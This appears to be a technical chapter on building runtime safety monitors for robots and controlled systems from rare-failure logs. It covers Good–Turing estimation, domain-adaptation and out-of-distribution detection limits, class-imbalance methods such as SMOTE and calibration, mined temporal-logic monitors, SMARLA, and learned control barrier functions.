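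The second car's hazards have a heavy tail. Each rare kind adds almost nothing to the risk, but there are so many that together they make up most of it. Both cars would meet about 1,000 surprises during testing. In the first car's log, probably no kind would appear exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate would be zero. In the second car's log, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be the only one of their kind, so the estimate would be 99%.

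The fleet is somewhere in between. If its engineers fixed all 60 known kinds, about 30 violations per million trips would remain. If these came from 30 kinds that each happen once per million trips, another million trips would reveal about 19 of them, and fixing those would leave about 11 violations per million. But if they came from 30,000 kinds that each happen once per billion trips, another million trips would reveal about 30 kinds, and fixing those would lower the rate by only 0.1%.

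Estimates of how heavy the tail is on real roads depend partly on judgement. Koopman's 2018 slide on it has a question mark in the title, but in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* Koopman argues more confidently that companies have spent tens of billions of dollars finding out that there are too many rare cases to catch them all. Many of these cases are new combinations of ordinary things. For example, if a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, a car should stop, let the pedestrian cross, and then drive on, but if a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign. Just 50 ordinary features form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples.

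In principle, a heavy tail of rare kinds of failure is less damaging to a monitor than to a programme of repairs. A repair usually removes only one cause. Thousands of different causes might make a robot tilt before it falls, and a monitor that responds to the tilt could catch them all. Whether it does depends on how closely the kinds of failure missing from the log resemble those in it.

### From known kinds to new ones

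Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give a limit on how badly a classifier can do when conditions change. They call the conditions that supplied the training data the source, S, and the conditions where people will use the classifier the target, T. Here S would be the situations behind the log and T would be situations that include new kinds of violation. For every candidate monitor h in a set H, with high probability,

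error on T ≤ error on S + ½d(S, T) + c + λ.

**The error on S** is the share of situations like those in the log that the monitor gets wrong. Builders can estimate it by testing the monitor on records they kept out of training.

**The divergence d(S, T)** measures how much the two sets of conditions differ in ways relevant to H. Any two candidate monitors disagree on some share of cases in S and some share in T. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those shares, over all pairs of candidates. Builders need recordings from T to estimate it, but they don't need labels, because it depends only on where the candidates disagree. A company moving to a new city could get recordings from a few weeks of supervised trips, but there are none for a kind of violation that has never happened.

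**The sampling term c** accounts for the error in estimating the divergence from a finite number of recordings. It equals 4√[(2v ln 2m + ln(2/δ))/m], where m is the number of unlabelled recordings from each side, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and v is the VC dimension of H, a measure of how flexible the candidates are. With a million recordings from each side, δ = 5% and a very simple set of candidates with v = 10, c is 0.07. With v = 10,000, c exceeds 2, which makes the bound useless because an error rate can't be higher than 1.

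**The last term, λ,** is the lowest combined error on S and T that any single candidate achieves. If kerb falls and trapped wheels both begin with a sudden tilt, one rule about tilting works for both and λ is small. But suppose a steady, level approach was always safe in the log, and in the new conditions it often ends at a glass door that the sensors cannot distinguish from an open corridor. No candidate can then be right in both settings, so λ is large. Calculating λ requires labels from T, so the log alone is not enough.

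The bound is also less informative when violations are rare, because it applies to overall error, and a monitor that never raises an alarm is wrong on only 0.02% of the fleet's trips. To learn anything about missed violations, a builder has to give violations more weight, for instance by defining S and T so that half the cases in each are violations.

A better training method cannot remove the need for these assumptions. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) showed in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that a learner with labelled data from the source but only unlabelled data from the target needs both a small divergence and a small λ for a general guarantee. The assumption that identical situations get identical labels in both places, which many researchers had relied on, cannot replace either condition.

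One of their examples uses points along a line. The training cases are at odd-numbered positions and are all safe, while the new cases are at even-numbered positions and are all dangerous. Each candidate monitor is a threshold that splits the line in two. The two sets of points interleave so finely that the divergence between them is tiny, and no position has two labels. A monitor trained on the odd positions still treats almost the whole line as safe and misses nearly every dangerous case.

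Their proofs rely on the fact that two worlds can produce the same training data even though the new situations are dangerous in one and safe in the other. The data therefore gives the learner no basis for choosing between them, and any monitor learned from that data will be wrong on at least half of the new cases in one of the two worlds.

### Recognising the unfamiliar

A builder can try to avoid this problem by training a monitor only on ordinary operation and having it flag everything else. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when that is possible. They count the task as learnable if one algorithm approaches the best achievable performance as its training data grow, for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration.

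Without restrictions on the data, the task is not learnable. The main obstacle is overlap, where the same input can be either familiar or unfamiliar data. If a robot's camera image just before it hits a glass door could equally have come from an uneventful trip, no amount of ordinary data will help. Fang and colleagues also found that ruling out overlap is not enough for many standard sets of classifiers, because unfamiliar data can lie arbitrarily close to familiar data. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved similar results in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* for the AUC, which covers all alarm thresholds, so choosing the right threshold would not be enough to remove the difficulty.

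The task becomes learnable under stronger conditions, such as when unfamiliar data always lie more than some fixed distance τ from the familiar data. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) analyse a detector that accepts an input only if the assumptions rule out its being unfamiliar. If τ is known, the detector accepts anything within τ of a training example and flags the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the examples fill in the familiar region. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that the task is learnable without a fixed gap if the two kinds of data do not overlap and the probability density of either is smooth enough.

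Covering the familiar region can take a huge amount of data. If a robot has ten sensor readings and each ranges over ten times τ, there are ten billion cells of width τ, and the log would need examples in most of those that ordinary trips visit. Builders can reduce the number of cells by measuring distance between a few learned features instead of raw readings, but new violations then have to differ clearly from the logged examples in those features.

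Both approaches therefore depend on an assumption about unrecorded kinds of violation. A classifier trained on past violations can catch new kinds only if they share features with known ones, and an anomaly detector can catch them only if they look different from ordinary operation. Builders can't confirm either assumption from the log, but they can gather evidence by withholding each known kind from training in turn and testing the monitor on it.

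They can then combine the result with the Good–Turing estimate. Suppose the fleet's monitor had the same recall on familiar and withheld kinds as the guard model that Feng and colleagues tested. If 15% of future violations were of new kinds, its overall recall would be 0.85 × 90.8% + 0.15 × 38.8%, or about 83%. This assumes that future new kinds are no stranger than the ones the engineers withheld, which may be optimistic because the kinds that have already happened tend to be the more common ones.

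### Sorting failures automatically

All these estimates require someone to sort the logged failures into kinds, which is slow when the records are videos. Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, used AI models to do it. Their program takes the frames around each failure and drops those that look much like the last frame it kept. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, then writes an explanation of what went wrong. A second model groups the explanations several times under differently worded instructions and merges the results into one list. It then assigns each failure to the kinds that fit and marks failures that fit none as outliers.

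Gupta and colleagues checked the results on a set of failed kitchen tasks that experts had sorted into eight kinds. The merged list covered all eight. The individual explanations were less reliable. A language model judged that they matched the experts' explanations for 76% of the simulated failures and 57% of those on a real robot. Such mistakes would affect a Good–Turing estimate, because a wrong explanation can make a familiar failure look like a one-off. Merging can instead hide real one-offs by putting them in larger groups. Gupta and colleagues note that there is no single correct list.

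They then used the lists in a safety monitor. A vision-language model received recent camera images and the list of known kinds of failure, and predicted whether a violation was coming. They compared this monitor with classifiers trained on labelled examples, and with the same model without the list. The table gives F1 scores in per cent, where F1 is 2PR/(P + R), P is precision and R is recall.

| Monitor | Driving, familiar data | Driving, another dataset | Indoor robot, familiar data | Indoor robot, another building |
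|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised classifier | 65.3 | 25.2 | 78.8 | 22.4 |
| Vision-language model without the list | 54.1 | 69.6 | 67.4 | 40.5 |
| Vision-language model with the list | 71.4 | 77.9 | 77.2 | 50.0 |

On familiar indoor data, the supervised classifier and the monitor with the list did about equally well. On 300 trajectories from another building, the classifier's score fell by 56 points and the score of the monitor with the list fell by 27. A score of 50 is still poor, because a monitor that flagged all 300 trajectories would score 67 if half of them ended in a collision.

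The list helped in every test, but on unfamiliar data the vision-language model had most of its advantage over the classifiers without it. In the other building, the model beat the classifier by 18 points without the list, and the list added another 9.5. On the other driving dataset, it won by 44 points without the list, and the list added 8. The model had learned about doors, walls and traffic from a huge amount of material outside the log, which probably gave it features that carry over to new places.

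Testing in a new building is also different from testing on a new kind of failure, because many of the robot's collisions there may have involved glass doors, narrow gaps or other hazards already on the list.

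## Training a classifier when violations are rare

Suppose the fleet's engineers improve their monitor's recall from 90% to 95%, while its false positive rate stays at 1%. Over the next million trips, the monitor catches 190 of the 200 violations but still raises about 10,000 false alarms, so its precision increases only from 1.8% to 1.9%. Safe trips outnumber violations by 5,000 to 1, so precision depends almost entirely on the false positive rate.

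Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, write the relationship as

precision = Rπ / (Rπ + F(1 − π)),

where R is recall, F is the false positive rate and π is the share of cases that are violations. With R = 95% and π = 1/5,000, half of the alarms are real only if F is about 0.019%. The engineers would have to cut false alarms from about 10,000 to 190 per million trips.

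### Measures that hide false alarms

Accuracy, the share of all cases that a monitor classifies correctly, is almost useless when violations are rare. The fleet's monitor has an accuracy of 99.0%, while a monitor that never raises an alarm has 99.98%. Intharah and colleagues cite a real example from breast cancer screening, in which a decision tree was about 97% accurate and calling every case healthy would have been 97.68% accurate.

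The AUC also hides the problem. Cutting false alarms from 10,000 to 190 moves the monitor's point on the ROC curve by less than 1% of the graph's width, and adds at most 0.01 to the AUC if the rest of the curve stays the same. A **precision-recall curve**, which plots precision against recall at every threshold, shows the same improvement as a rise in precision from 1.9% to 50%. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) gives the same warning about medical models, which can have a high AUC but very low precision when the disease is rare.

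A precision-recall curve is informative only if the test data contain violations at their real rate. The monitor with 1.9% precision would have 99% precision on a test set that was half violations.

### Counting incidents instead of readings

Suppose the robots log ten readings a second, and engineers label the last ten seconds before each violation as unsafe. The 200 violations then yield 20,000 unsafe readings, but consecutive readings from one fall are nearly identical. A formula from survey statistics estimates that n readings carry roughly as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones, where m is the number of readings per incident and ρ is the correlation between readings from the same incident. With m = 100 and ρ = 0.9, the 20,000 readings carry about as much information as 222 independent ones.

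The number of violations also limits how precisely a test can measure a monitor's recall. If a monitor catches 38 of 40 violations in a test set, a standard 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 83% to 99%. Treating the 4,000 readings from those violations as independent would give an interval of 94.3% to 95.7%, which is far too narrow.

A large dataset can contain fewer independent examples than its sample count suggests. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) used 2,646,000 samples to train and test monitors for automatic insulin pumps, all from 17,640 simulations of 20 virtual patients.

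Engineers have to put all the readings from one incident in either the training data or the test data, just as Dario and colleagues kept all the pictures of a runway together. Otherwise a monitor can do well on the test data by memorising the 200 incidents.

### How long before a violation to start labelling

Suppose a robot's sensors first show signs of a fall from a kerb two seconds before it happens. If engineers label the last ten seconds as unsafe, eight of those seconds are ordinary driving. A monitor that flagged exactly the two dangerous seconds would appear to have a recall of 20% per reading, and training would push it towards flagging ordinary driving as well. If they label only the last half second, training treats the 1.5 seconds before that as safe, so the monitor learns not to raise an alarm when the robot could still have braked.

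Researchers differ widely in how much of the period before a failure they label as unsafe. Brunello, Della Monica and colleagues (2023), in *Monitors That Learn From Failures*, followed earlier work in treating the last 30% of each simulated jet engine's life as faulty. Zhou and colleagues trained several standard classifiers to compare with their own monitor, and labelled a step as unsafe if any hazard followed later in the 12-hour simulation. Some of those steps came before the fault had started, when no classifier could have predicted it. This may partly explain why the standard classifiers did worse than Zhou and colleagues' monitor.

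A sensible window starts early enough for the robot to stop, but not before the sensors show signs of the coming violation. Sometimes no such window exists, and the robot needs better sensors or a lower speed. Engineers can also leave out of the training data any seconds they are unsure how to label.

Scoring a monitor by incident also helps. Zhou and colleagues count a hazard as predicted if an alarm came within a fixed time before it, and an alarm as false if no hazard followed within that time. They also measure the time between the alarm and the hazard.

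### Weighting and resampling

Most classifiers produce a probability p of a violation, and training adjusts them to minimise a total penalty, or loss, over all records. The simplest remedy for rarity is to give violations more weight:

L = −Σ [w₁ y ln p + w₀ (1 − y) ln(1 − p)].

With w₁ = w₀, the 200 violations have little influence on the total. Setting w₁/w₀ to 4,999 gives the two classes equal influence. If the model is flexible enough to fit the data well, the weights simply multiply the odds of a violation:

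p_w/(1 − p_w) = (w₁/w₀) × p/(1 − p).

Weighting violations to count as much in total as safe trips gives a trip with the average risk of 1 in 5,000 a score of 0.5. The order of the trips stays the same, so a threshold of 0.5 on the weighted score flags the same trips as a threshold of 0.0002 on the unweighted one. But if the model is too simple to fit all the data, weights can improve the order by changing which errors the model makes.

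**Undersampling** keeps all the violations but only a share β of the safe records, which multiplies the odds of a violation by 1/β. To balance the classes, the fleet would keep 200 safe trips and discard 999,600. It would lose nearly all its examples of odd but harmless events, such as a bump over a hose, and those examples are needed to help the monitor avoid false alarms.

**Oversampling** repeats the violations, which has much the same effect as weighting them. A popular variant called SMOTE creates artificial violations instead. It picks a recorded violation x_i and one of its nearest neighbours x_j among the other violations, usually out of five, and places a new point at random on the line between them:

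x_new = x_i + λ(x_j − x_i), with λ between 0 and 1.

Creating synthetic violations by interpolating between neighbouring ones suits a log with many similar violations. In the fleet's log, 30 violations are each the only one of its kind, so interpolation would mix them with violations of other kinds. A point halfway between a fall from a kerb and a collision with a glass door may not describe anything that could happen to a robot.

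SMOTE can also leak test data into training if engineers apply it before splitting the log, because some artificial points will lie between a training violation and a test violation. Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of published applications make this mistake. They cite a review of more than 20 studies on predicting premature birth, whose near-perfect results fell sharply when the reviewers split the data first.

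The political scientists Gary King and Langche Zeng proposed a correction for logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted features and a constant to get the log-odds of an event. If violations make up a share ȳ of the training sample and a share τ of real cases, the correction subtracts

ln[((1 − τ)/τ) × (ȳ/(1 − ȳ))]

from the constant. For a sample of 200 violations and 2,000 safe trips, this is about 6.2. It restores realistic probabilities without changing the order of the trips. King and Zeng also showed that logistic regression tends to underestimate the probability of rare events when it has few examples. In the simplest case, with no features, the log-odds are too low by about 1/(2K) on average, where K is the number of events. For a kind of violation with five examples the bias is 0.1, but the typical random error is about 0.45, so correcting the bias helps only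 a little.

**Focal loss** reduces the influence of records that the model already classifies well. It multiplies the usual penalty by (1 − p_t)^γ, where p_t is the probability the model gives to the correct label. With γ = 2, the penalty for a safe trip is multiplied by 0.0001 if the model gives the correct label a probability of 99%, and by 0.25 if it gives 50%. The drawback is that focal loss treats wrongly labelled records like difficult ones, so eight seconds of ordinary driving labelled unsafe would keep most of their influence.

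None of these methods adds information about a kind of violation that is missing from the log. If no robot has ever caught a wheel in a tram rail, the loss has no term for that violation, whatever the weights. SMOTE places its artificial points only between recorded violations. Weighting violations more heavily may still help the classifier catch more new kinds at a fixed threshold of 0.5, but lowering the original model's threshold would do the same. Both changes would also cause more false alarms. Engineers could give each kind equal total weight so that the 45 kerb falls don't dominate training. This might make the classifier rely more on warning signs that many kinds share, though half of the kinds would still be represented by only one incident each.

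### Damage to probabilities

Suppose a violation costs the company 1,000 times as much as a needless stop. A robot should stop when the probability of a violation exceeds about 1 in 1,000. If the monitor was trained on balanced data and outputs 0.5 for an average trip, this rule would stop nearly every robot. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match the real frequencies, meaning that violations follow about 1% of the situations it scores at 1%.

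Resampling often damages calibration. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) found that logistic regression strongly overestimated the probability of the rare outcome after undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE. Resampling did not improve the AUC, and moving the classification threshold instead gave the same balance between missed cases and false alarms.

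Andersen and colleagues found a similar pattern in ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients, using several kinds of model. Resampling lowered the AUC by 0.002 to 0.01 and raised the Brier score (the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes) by 0.029 to 0.080.

*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) measured the average gap between predicted probabilities and real frequencies for two kinds of model built from many decision trees. The gap was 0.052 with no correction for class imbalance, 0.058 with class weights, 0.061 with SMOTE, 0.064 with repeated examples and 0.186 with undersampling. On a dataset with 34 positive cases and 70 times as many negative ones, undersampling raised the gap from 0.008 to 0.395.

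Liu blames that jump mostly on the tiny training set of about 50 cases, because a model trained on another balanced sample of the same size did equally badly. But both samples were balanced, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of training on an artificial violation rate.

In Liu's tests, fitting a curve that converts scores back into probabilities repaired most of the damage, reducing the gap after SMOTE from 0.061 to 0.021. Fitting the curve requires held-back data with violations at their real rate, and Liu set aside 30% of the training data for it. Setting aside the same share of the fleet's data would remove 60 of its 200 violations from classifier training.

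The evidence on whether resampling improves ranking is more mixed. Intharah and colleagues compared SMOTE with no resampling across many datasets and models. SMOTE did better in 83.5% of the comparisons on a measure that combines recall with the share of safe cases correctly passed, but in only 34.3% on the area under the precision-recall curve. With two strong types of model, tuning the threshold worked better than SMOTE even on the first measure. They also describe an independent benchmark of 104 datasets in which SMOTE raised the average AUC of single decision trees from 0.812 to 0.881. The AUC covers all thresholds, so this can't be a threshold effect, and resampling may be worth trying with weaker models. For a strong model, the fleet's engineers would probably do better to train on the original data and tune the threshold.

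### Simulated violations

A simulator can supply violations that are not in the log. Zhou and colleagues injected faults into the software of a simulated artificial pancreas, a device that measures a diabetic patient's blood glucose and doses insulin. They set variables to zero, froze them, pushed them to their limits or added errors to them, and simulated 882 such faults for each virtual patient.

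They used the resulting hazards to fit thresholds in rules they had drawn up from a hazard analysis. One rule forbids the pump to reduce insulin when glucose is above target and rising, while the insulin already in the body is falling and below a threshold fitted to each patient from the simulations. In simulation, the monitor prevented 54% of hazards by correcting the pump's commands.

The rule concerns glucose, insulin and the pump's command, regardless of what caused the command, so it could catch a software fault that nobody simulated if the fault leads to the same kind of bad command. But Zhou and colleagues assumed that the glucose readings were correct and that patients neither ate nor exercised during the simulation, so their results give no evidence about a faulty sensor or an unexpected meal.

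Similarly, the robot company could simulate a wheel dropping into a tram rail, but only if someone thought of tram rails or a random search happened to produce that case. The simulator would also have to reproduce the jolt and tilt accurately enough for the monitor to recognise them on a real street. Since engineers choose how many violations to simulate, they also have to correct the monitor's probabilities, as they do after resampling.

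### Formulas mined from unbalanced records

In *Mining Specifications for Predictive Safety Monitoring*, Nesterini, Bartocci and colleagues (2025) built human-readable monitors that consist of formulas in signal temporal logic, a language for conditions on measurements over time, such as "the distance always stays above five metres". Each formula also gives a number called robustness, which is positive if a recording satisfies the condition and negative if it does not. Its magnitude increases as the recording gets further from the boundary between satisfying and violating the condition.

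Nesterini and colleagues simulated two driving tasks. In one, a car uses a camera to follow another car and may mistake a roadside box for that car. In the other, a car has to change lanes before it reaches some traffic cones. The simulator tracks the true distances, so it can label each run as safe or unsafe, but the monitor has only what the car can observe. Each task had 2,000 training runs, of which about 15% were unsafe in the first task and 5% in the second. They removed the last 100 simulation steps from every run so that the monitor had to predict the outcome in advance.

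Their program starts with a random formula, fits its numbers to the data, and then repeatedly replaces parts of it. It always keeps a change that lowers the cost and sometimes accepts one that raises it, to avoid getting stuck. The cost is the sum of the following expression for safe runs and for unsafe runs:

m + r/2 + 2 × [1 if m > 0.7, otherwise 0].

Here m is the share of that class the formula misclassifies, and r is the average size of the robustness on those errors, scaled between 0 and 1. A formula that labels every run safe misclassifies only 5% of the cone runs, but its penalty is at least 3 because it misclassifies all the unsafe ones. The program mines ten formulas, each from a different 200 runs, adds up their robustness, and treats a negative total as a sign of danger.

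On 400 test runs of the car-following task, the monitor detected an average of 53 out of 69 violations, or 77%, with a precision of 95%. Two of the three older methods classified every run as safe, and the third detected two violations. In the cone task, a method that classified everything as safe was 94% accurate, slightly above the monitor's 93%, although the monitor detected 96% of violations.

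The 93% accuracy means 28 errors on average. Only about one of these was a missed violation, so roughly 7% of safe runs must have set off a false alarm. Precision averaged 81% across the ten repetitions, which suggests that a few of them produced most of the false alarms.

Results barely changed when Nesterini and colleagues reduced the share of unsafe runs to 5% in the first task and 2.5% in the second. That is still more than 100 times the fleet's rate. Predictions in the cone task were perfect with only 50 steps of warning, but the researchers suspect this may be too late to avoid a crash.

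The tests were also easier than real driving, because the monitor classified each run only once, exactly 100 steps before the end. On the road, it would have to classify continuously, without information about when the run will end. One mined formula requires the second-largest object detected by the car's vision system to be big enough near the end of the recording. At the start of a run, when the cones are far away and look small, this formula would probably signal danger.

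Engineers can see what a readable formula might miss. For example, one formula from the car-following task limits the number of black pixels in the camera image after the first 321 steps. This makes sense for avoiding dark objects, but it is unlikely to help with pale ones.

Brunello and colleagues also mine temporal formulas, but their program keeps a growing pool of them and raises an alarm if any one matches. They tested it on hard-drive records, about 0.7% of which ended in failure. One formula describes a drive that stays above 45.6°C for three days and then develops unreadable sectors. The program removes formulas that cause too many false alarms, but does not penalise a formula for missing failures, since each may describe a different kind of failure. This suits a log with many rare kinds of failure, although every formula still starts from a recorded failure or a property written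 by an expert.

### SMARLA

SMARLA monitors an agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. Zolfagharian and colleagues tested it on three benchmark problems. SMARLA uses the agent's Q-values, which estimate the total future reward for each possible action, instead of the raw state. It divides each Q-value by a constant d, rounds up, and groups states that give the same results for every action. In a driving task, this reduced 115,730 states to 136 groups.

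SMARLA then represents a run as a list of ones and zeros that shows which groups the agent has visited so far. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, estimates the probability of a violation from this list at every step. Zolfagharian and colleagues raise an alarm when the upper end of a confidence interval around this average reaches 50%. The interval reflects how much the trees disagree, and adding more trees would shrink it even without new data. It is therefore not a reliable range for the true risk, but using its upper end does make the alarm go off earlier.

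The monitor was tested on 1,000 new runs of each of three tasks. In Mountain-Car, a car tries to climb out of a valley without crossing its left edge. In Cart-Pole, a cart balances a pole without leaving its track. In the highway task, a car has to avoid collisions. The precision figures below are calculated from the counts.

| Task | Unsafe training runs | Violations caught | False alarms | Precision | Average warning |
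|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain-Car | 279 of 2,200 | 132 of 132 | 2 of 868 | 99% | 74 steps |
| Cart-Pole | 215 of 2,200 | 99 of 99 | 11 of 901 | 90% | 104 steps |
| Highway driving | 222 of 4,000 | 40 of 59 | 46 of 941 | 47% | 3 steps |

For highway driving, Zolfagharian and colleagues report a precision of about 96%. This is an average of the precision for safe and unsafe runs, weighted by the number of each, so it mostly reflects the safe runs. If violations were as rare as in the robot fleet, a monitor with the same recall and false positive rate would have a precision of about 0.3%. They also report that 45% of the run remained when the alarm went off, but the runs were short, so the average warning was only three steps.

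Each task has only one kind of violation, so the tests measure how well SMARLA recognises new instances of a known kind. Zolfagharian and colleagues argue that Q-values can help it generalise to unseen states, because the agent's estimates of future reward may change in a familiar way before a violation. That seems plausible for hazards that reduced the agent's reward during its own training, but the Q-values may look normal before a hazard that never did.

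SMARLA also ignores any group of states that did not appear in its training data. Zolfagharian and colleagues considered stopping the run when it reached such a group, but found that few of these groups appeared and that predictions were still correct without them. Those unfamiliar states might be the only warning of a new kind of violation, and a detector trained only on successful runs would treat them as a reason to raise the alarm.

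## Learning a barrier function from recorded trajectories

A control barrier function (CBF) can be used both to warn that a robot is about to hit a wall and to find actions that would prevent the collision, whereas a classifier's score only provides the warning. A CBF is a function B of the system's state x that is zero or positive on a chosen safe set and negative everywhere else. A falling value of B gives a warning, and how B varies with x shows which actions will keep the system inside the set.

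### The rate-of-change condition

The theory usually describes a system by the equation

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u,

where ẋ is the rate at which the state changes, u is the control (for example, the acceleration from the motors), f(x) is the drift when u = 0, and g(x) gives the effect of the control. B is a control barrier function if, in every state in the safe set, at least one available control satisfies

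∇B(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + αB(x) ≥ 0.

The first term is the rate of change of B under the control u, and α is a positive constant. The general theory also allows other increasing functions of B in place of αB. The condition lets B fall quickly while it is large, but not at all once it reaches zero. If B starts at 10 and α is 1 per second, B will still be at least about 3.7 after one second and about 1.4 after two, and it will never become negative.

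A system that starts in the safe set and always satisfies the condition therefore never leaves the set. Control theorists call this forward invariance. A classifier that predicts violations within the next ten seconds gives no such guarantee, because a state with a low score can still lead to one from which a violation is unavoidable.

Engineers can put the condition to work in a safety filter, a component that replaces a controller's action with the nearest one it judges safe. Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, describe the standard version. At each time step, the controller proposes an action u_ref and the filter finds the u that minimises

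‖u − u_ref‖²

while satisfying the condition above. If u_ref already satisfies it, the filter changes nothing. The condition is linear in u, so this is a quadratic program, a type of problem that a computer can solve about 1,000 times a second.

### A braking robot

Suppose a robot is driving straight at a wall. It is d metres away, its speed is v, and it can brake at up to a metres per second squared. It needs v²/2a metres to stop, so a suitable barrier function is

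B = d − v²/2a.

With a = 2, doubling the robot's speed from 2 to 4 metres per second quadruples the distance it needs, from 1 metre to 4 metres.

The distance d falls at rate v and the speed changes at rate u, so B changes at the rate −v − vu/a. Under full braking, u = −a and this rate is zero, so the condition holds whenever B is zero or more. Rearranging it gives the largest acceleration that the filter will allow:

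u ≤ a(αB/v − 1).

With α = 1 and v = 2, the robot has B = 2 and an acceleration limit of 0 when it is three metres from the wall, so it may keep its speed but not accelerate. At two metres it must brake at 1 metre per second squared or harder, and at one metre it must brake fully.

The distance d would not work as a barrier function by itself. It falls at rate v whatever the robot does at that moment, so no control can satisfy the condition close to the wall. Castañeda and colleagues describe this as one of the two main difficulties in designing a barrier function. The set of states the system can stay in is usually smaller than the obstacle-free set. The other difficulty is finding a function that satisfies the condition on that smaller set.

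Suppose the fleet's log contains only trips at 2 metres per second or less. Every robot that began to brake more than 1 metre from a wall stopped in time, so a classifier trained only on distance would put the boundary at about 1 metre. It would label a robot 3 metres from the wall at 4 metres per second as safe, but even under full braking that robot would hit the wall at 2 metres per second. Adding speed as an input wouldn't reliably fix this, because the log has no data on where the boundary should be at higher speeds.

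An engineer who uses the dynamics can do much better. The slow trips are enough to estimate a, and v²/2a then gives the correct stopping distance of 4 metres for a speed that appears nowhere in the log. This makes it possible to recognise a danger that no record contains, but only if the dynamics stay the same. If a wet pavement reduces a to 1, the stopping distances double to 2 and 8 metres. The formula also needs d as an input, so it can't help with a glass door that the sensors don't detect.

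### Guarantees from dense data

Few systems are simple enough for someone to write B by hand. *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Robey, Hu and colleagues, 2020) learns B from safe trajectories recorded by an expert, and proves that the learned function is valid under certain conditions. It assumes that the dynamics f and g are known.

They draw a small ball of radius ε around every recorded state and call the union of these balls D. They then scatter artificial points in a thin layer surrounding D, and look for a smooth function B that meets three requirements:

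- B is at least some positive margin at the recorded states, except those close to the layer.
- B is below some negative margin at the points in the layer.
- The rate-of-change condition holds with a margin m at every recorded state, using the action that the expert took there.

These requirements apply only at the sample points, so the proof extends them to the states in between using a Lipschitz constant L, which is an upper limit on how much a quantity can change per unit of distance. If the left-hand side of the rate-of-change condition is at least m at every recorded state, it is at least m − Lε anywhere within ε of one. The condition therefore holds throughout D if every state in D is within m/L of a recorded state. With m = 0.1 and L = 2, that distance is 0.05. A similar argument shows that B is negative throughout the layer, so the safe set cannot extend outside D.

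The data needed grow exponentially with the number of state variables, as with the distance-based detector described earlier. If the region is 100 times as wide as ε, the braking robot needs about 10,000 points. Two aircraft avoiding each other, one of Robey and colleagues' test problems, have six variables between them and would need a trillion. Robey and colleagues point out that experts visit only a small part of the possible states, so the region to cover is much smaller.

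This guarantee applies only to states within ε of a recorded one, so it does not cover generalisation to states farther from the data. A log of slow trips would give no certificate for travel at 4 metres per second. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism* (Tabbara and Sibai, 2025) likewise criticises this line of work for assuming that the data cover the whole region where the system will operate, so that the system never meets an unfamiliar state.

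The barrier may work outside the certified region. In a two-dimensional problem where Robey and colleagues checked all the conditions of their proof, the filtered system moved into the safe set even from starting points well outside D. They suggest that the smoothness requirements helped. But the problem had simple, known dynamics and no hidden hazards, so the result gives little reason to expect the same of a robot on a street.

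In *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021) extended the guarantee to systems with imperfect models and sensors, and tested the method on camera images in the driving simulator CARLA. The builder has to supply limits on the errors in the dynamics and sensor models. For a camera in unfamiliar conditions, such a limit may be as hard to establish as the safety of the system.

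### What safe demonstrations reveal

Neither method uses records of violations. Safe driving can still show what is dangerous, because careful drivers leave a visible gap around each hazard. Researchers in inverse constraint learning try to work out from such gaps which rule the driver was following.

Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) proved in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that, under idealised conditions, these methods recover the set of states from which failure is unavoidable, which control theorists call the backward reachable tube. This set is larger than the failure set, which contains only the states that are themselves failures, such as those in which a car is touching a tree. For the braking robot, the failure set is d ≤ 0 and the tube is every state where d is less than v²/2a.

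The proof starts from the fact that anyone who enters the tube will end up in the failure set. An expert avoiding the failure set must therefore avoid the whole tube. This is exactly how an expert told to avoid the tube would behave, so no collection of safe demonstrations can distinguish between the two experts.

The learning method compares the states that the expert visits with those visited by an imaginary driver who has the same goals but no constraint. It scores each state by

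ln(ρ_free(x)/ρ_expert(x)),

where ρ is how often each driver visits the state. The score is infinite where the expert never goes. To conclude that these places are exactly the tube, Qadri and colleagues assume that the expert sometimes visits every state outside it. In a real log, a perfectly safe alley that nobody happened to use would look just like a dangerous one. Combining demonstrations of many different tasks reduces this problem, because together they cover more of the safe states.

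Qadri and colleagues tested the result on a simulated car that had to drive around a circular obstacle. One version of the car could turn and change speed sharply, and the other was more sluggish. For each version, they trained a constraint on about 200 demonstrations with different starting points and goals, and separately calculated the true tube on a grid of eight million states. The learned constraints resembled the true tubes, and the sluggish car's tube was larger. They attribute the remaining errors to parts of the state space with few demonstrations.

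Safe trajectories therefore contain indirect information about when a crash became inevitable, which the log does not record. However, the learned boundary depends on the machine that produced the log. Suppose the fleet's engineers learn a boundary of 4 metres at 4 metres per second, and then fit better brakes with a = 4. The robots could now stop in 2 metres, so the old boundary makes them brake earlier than necessary.

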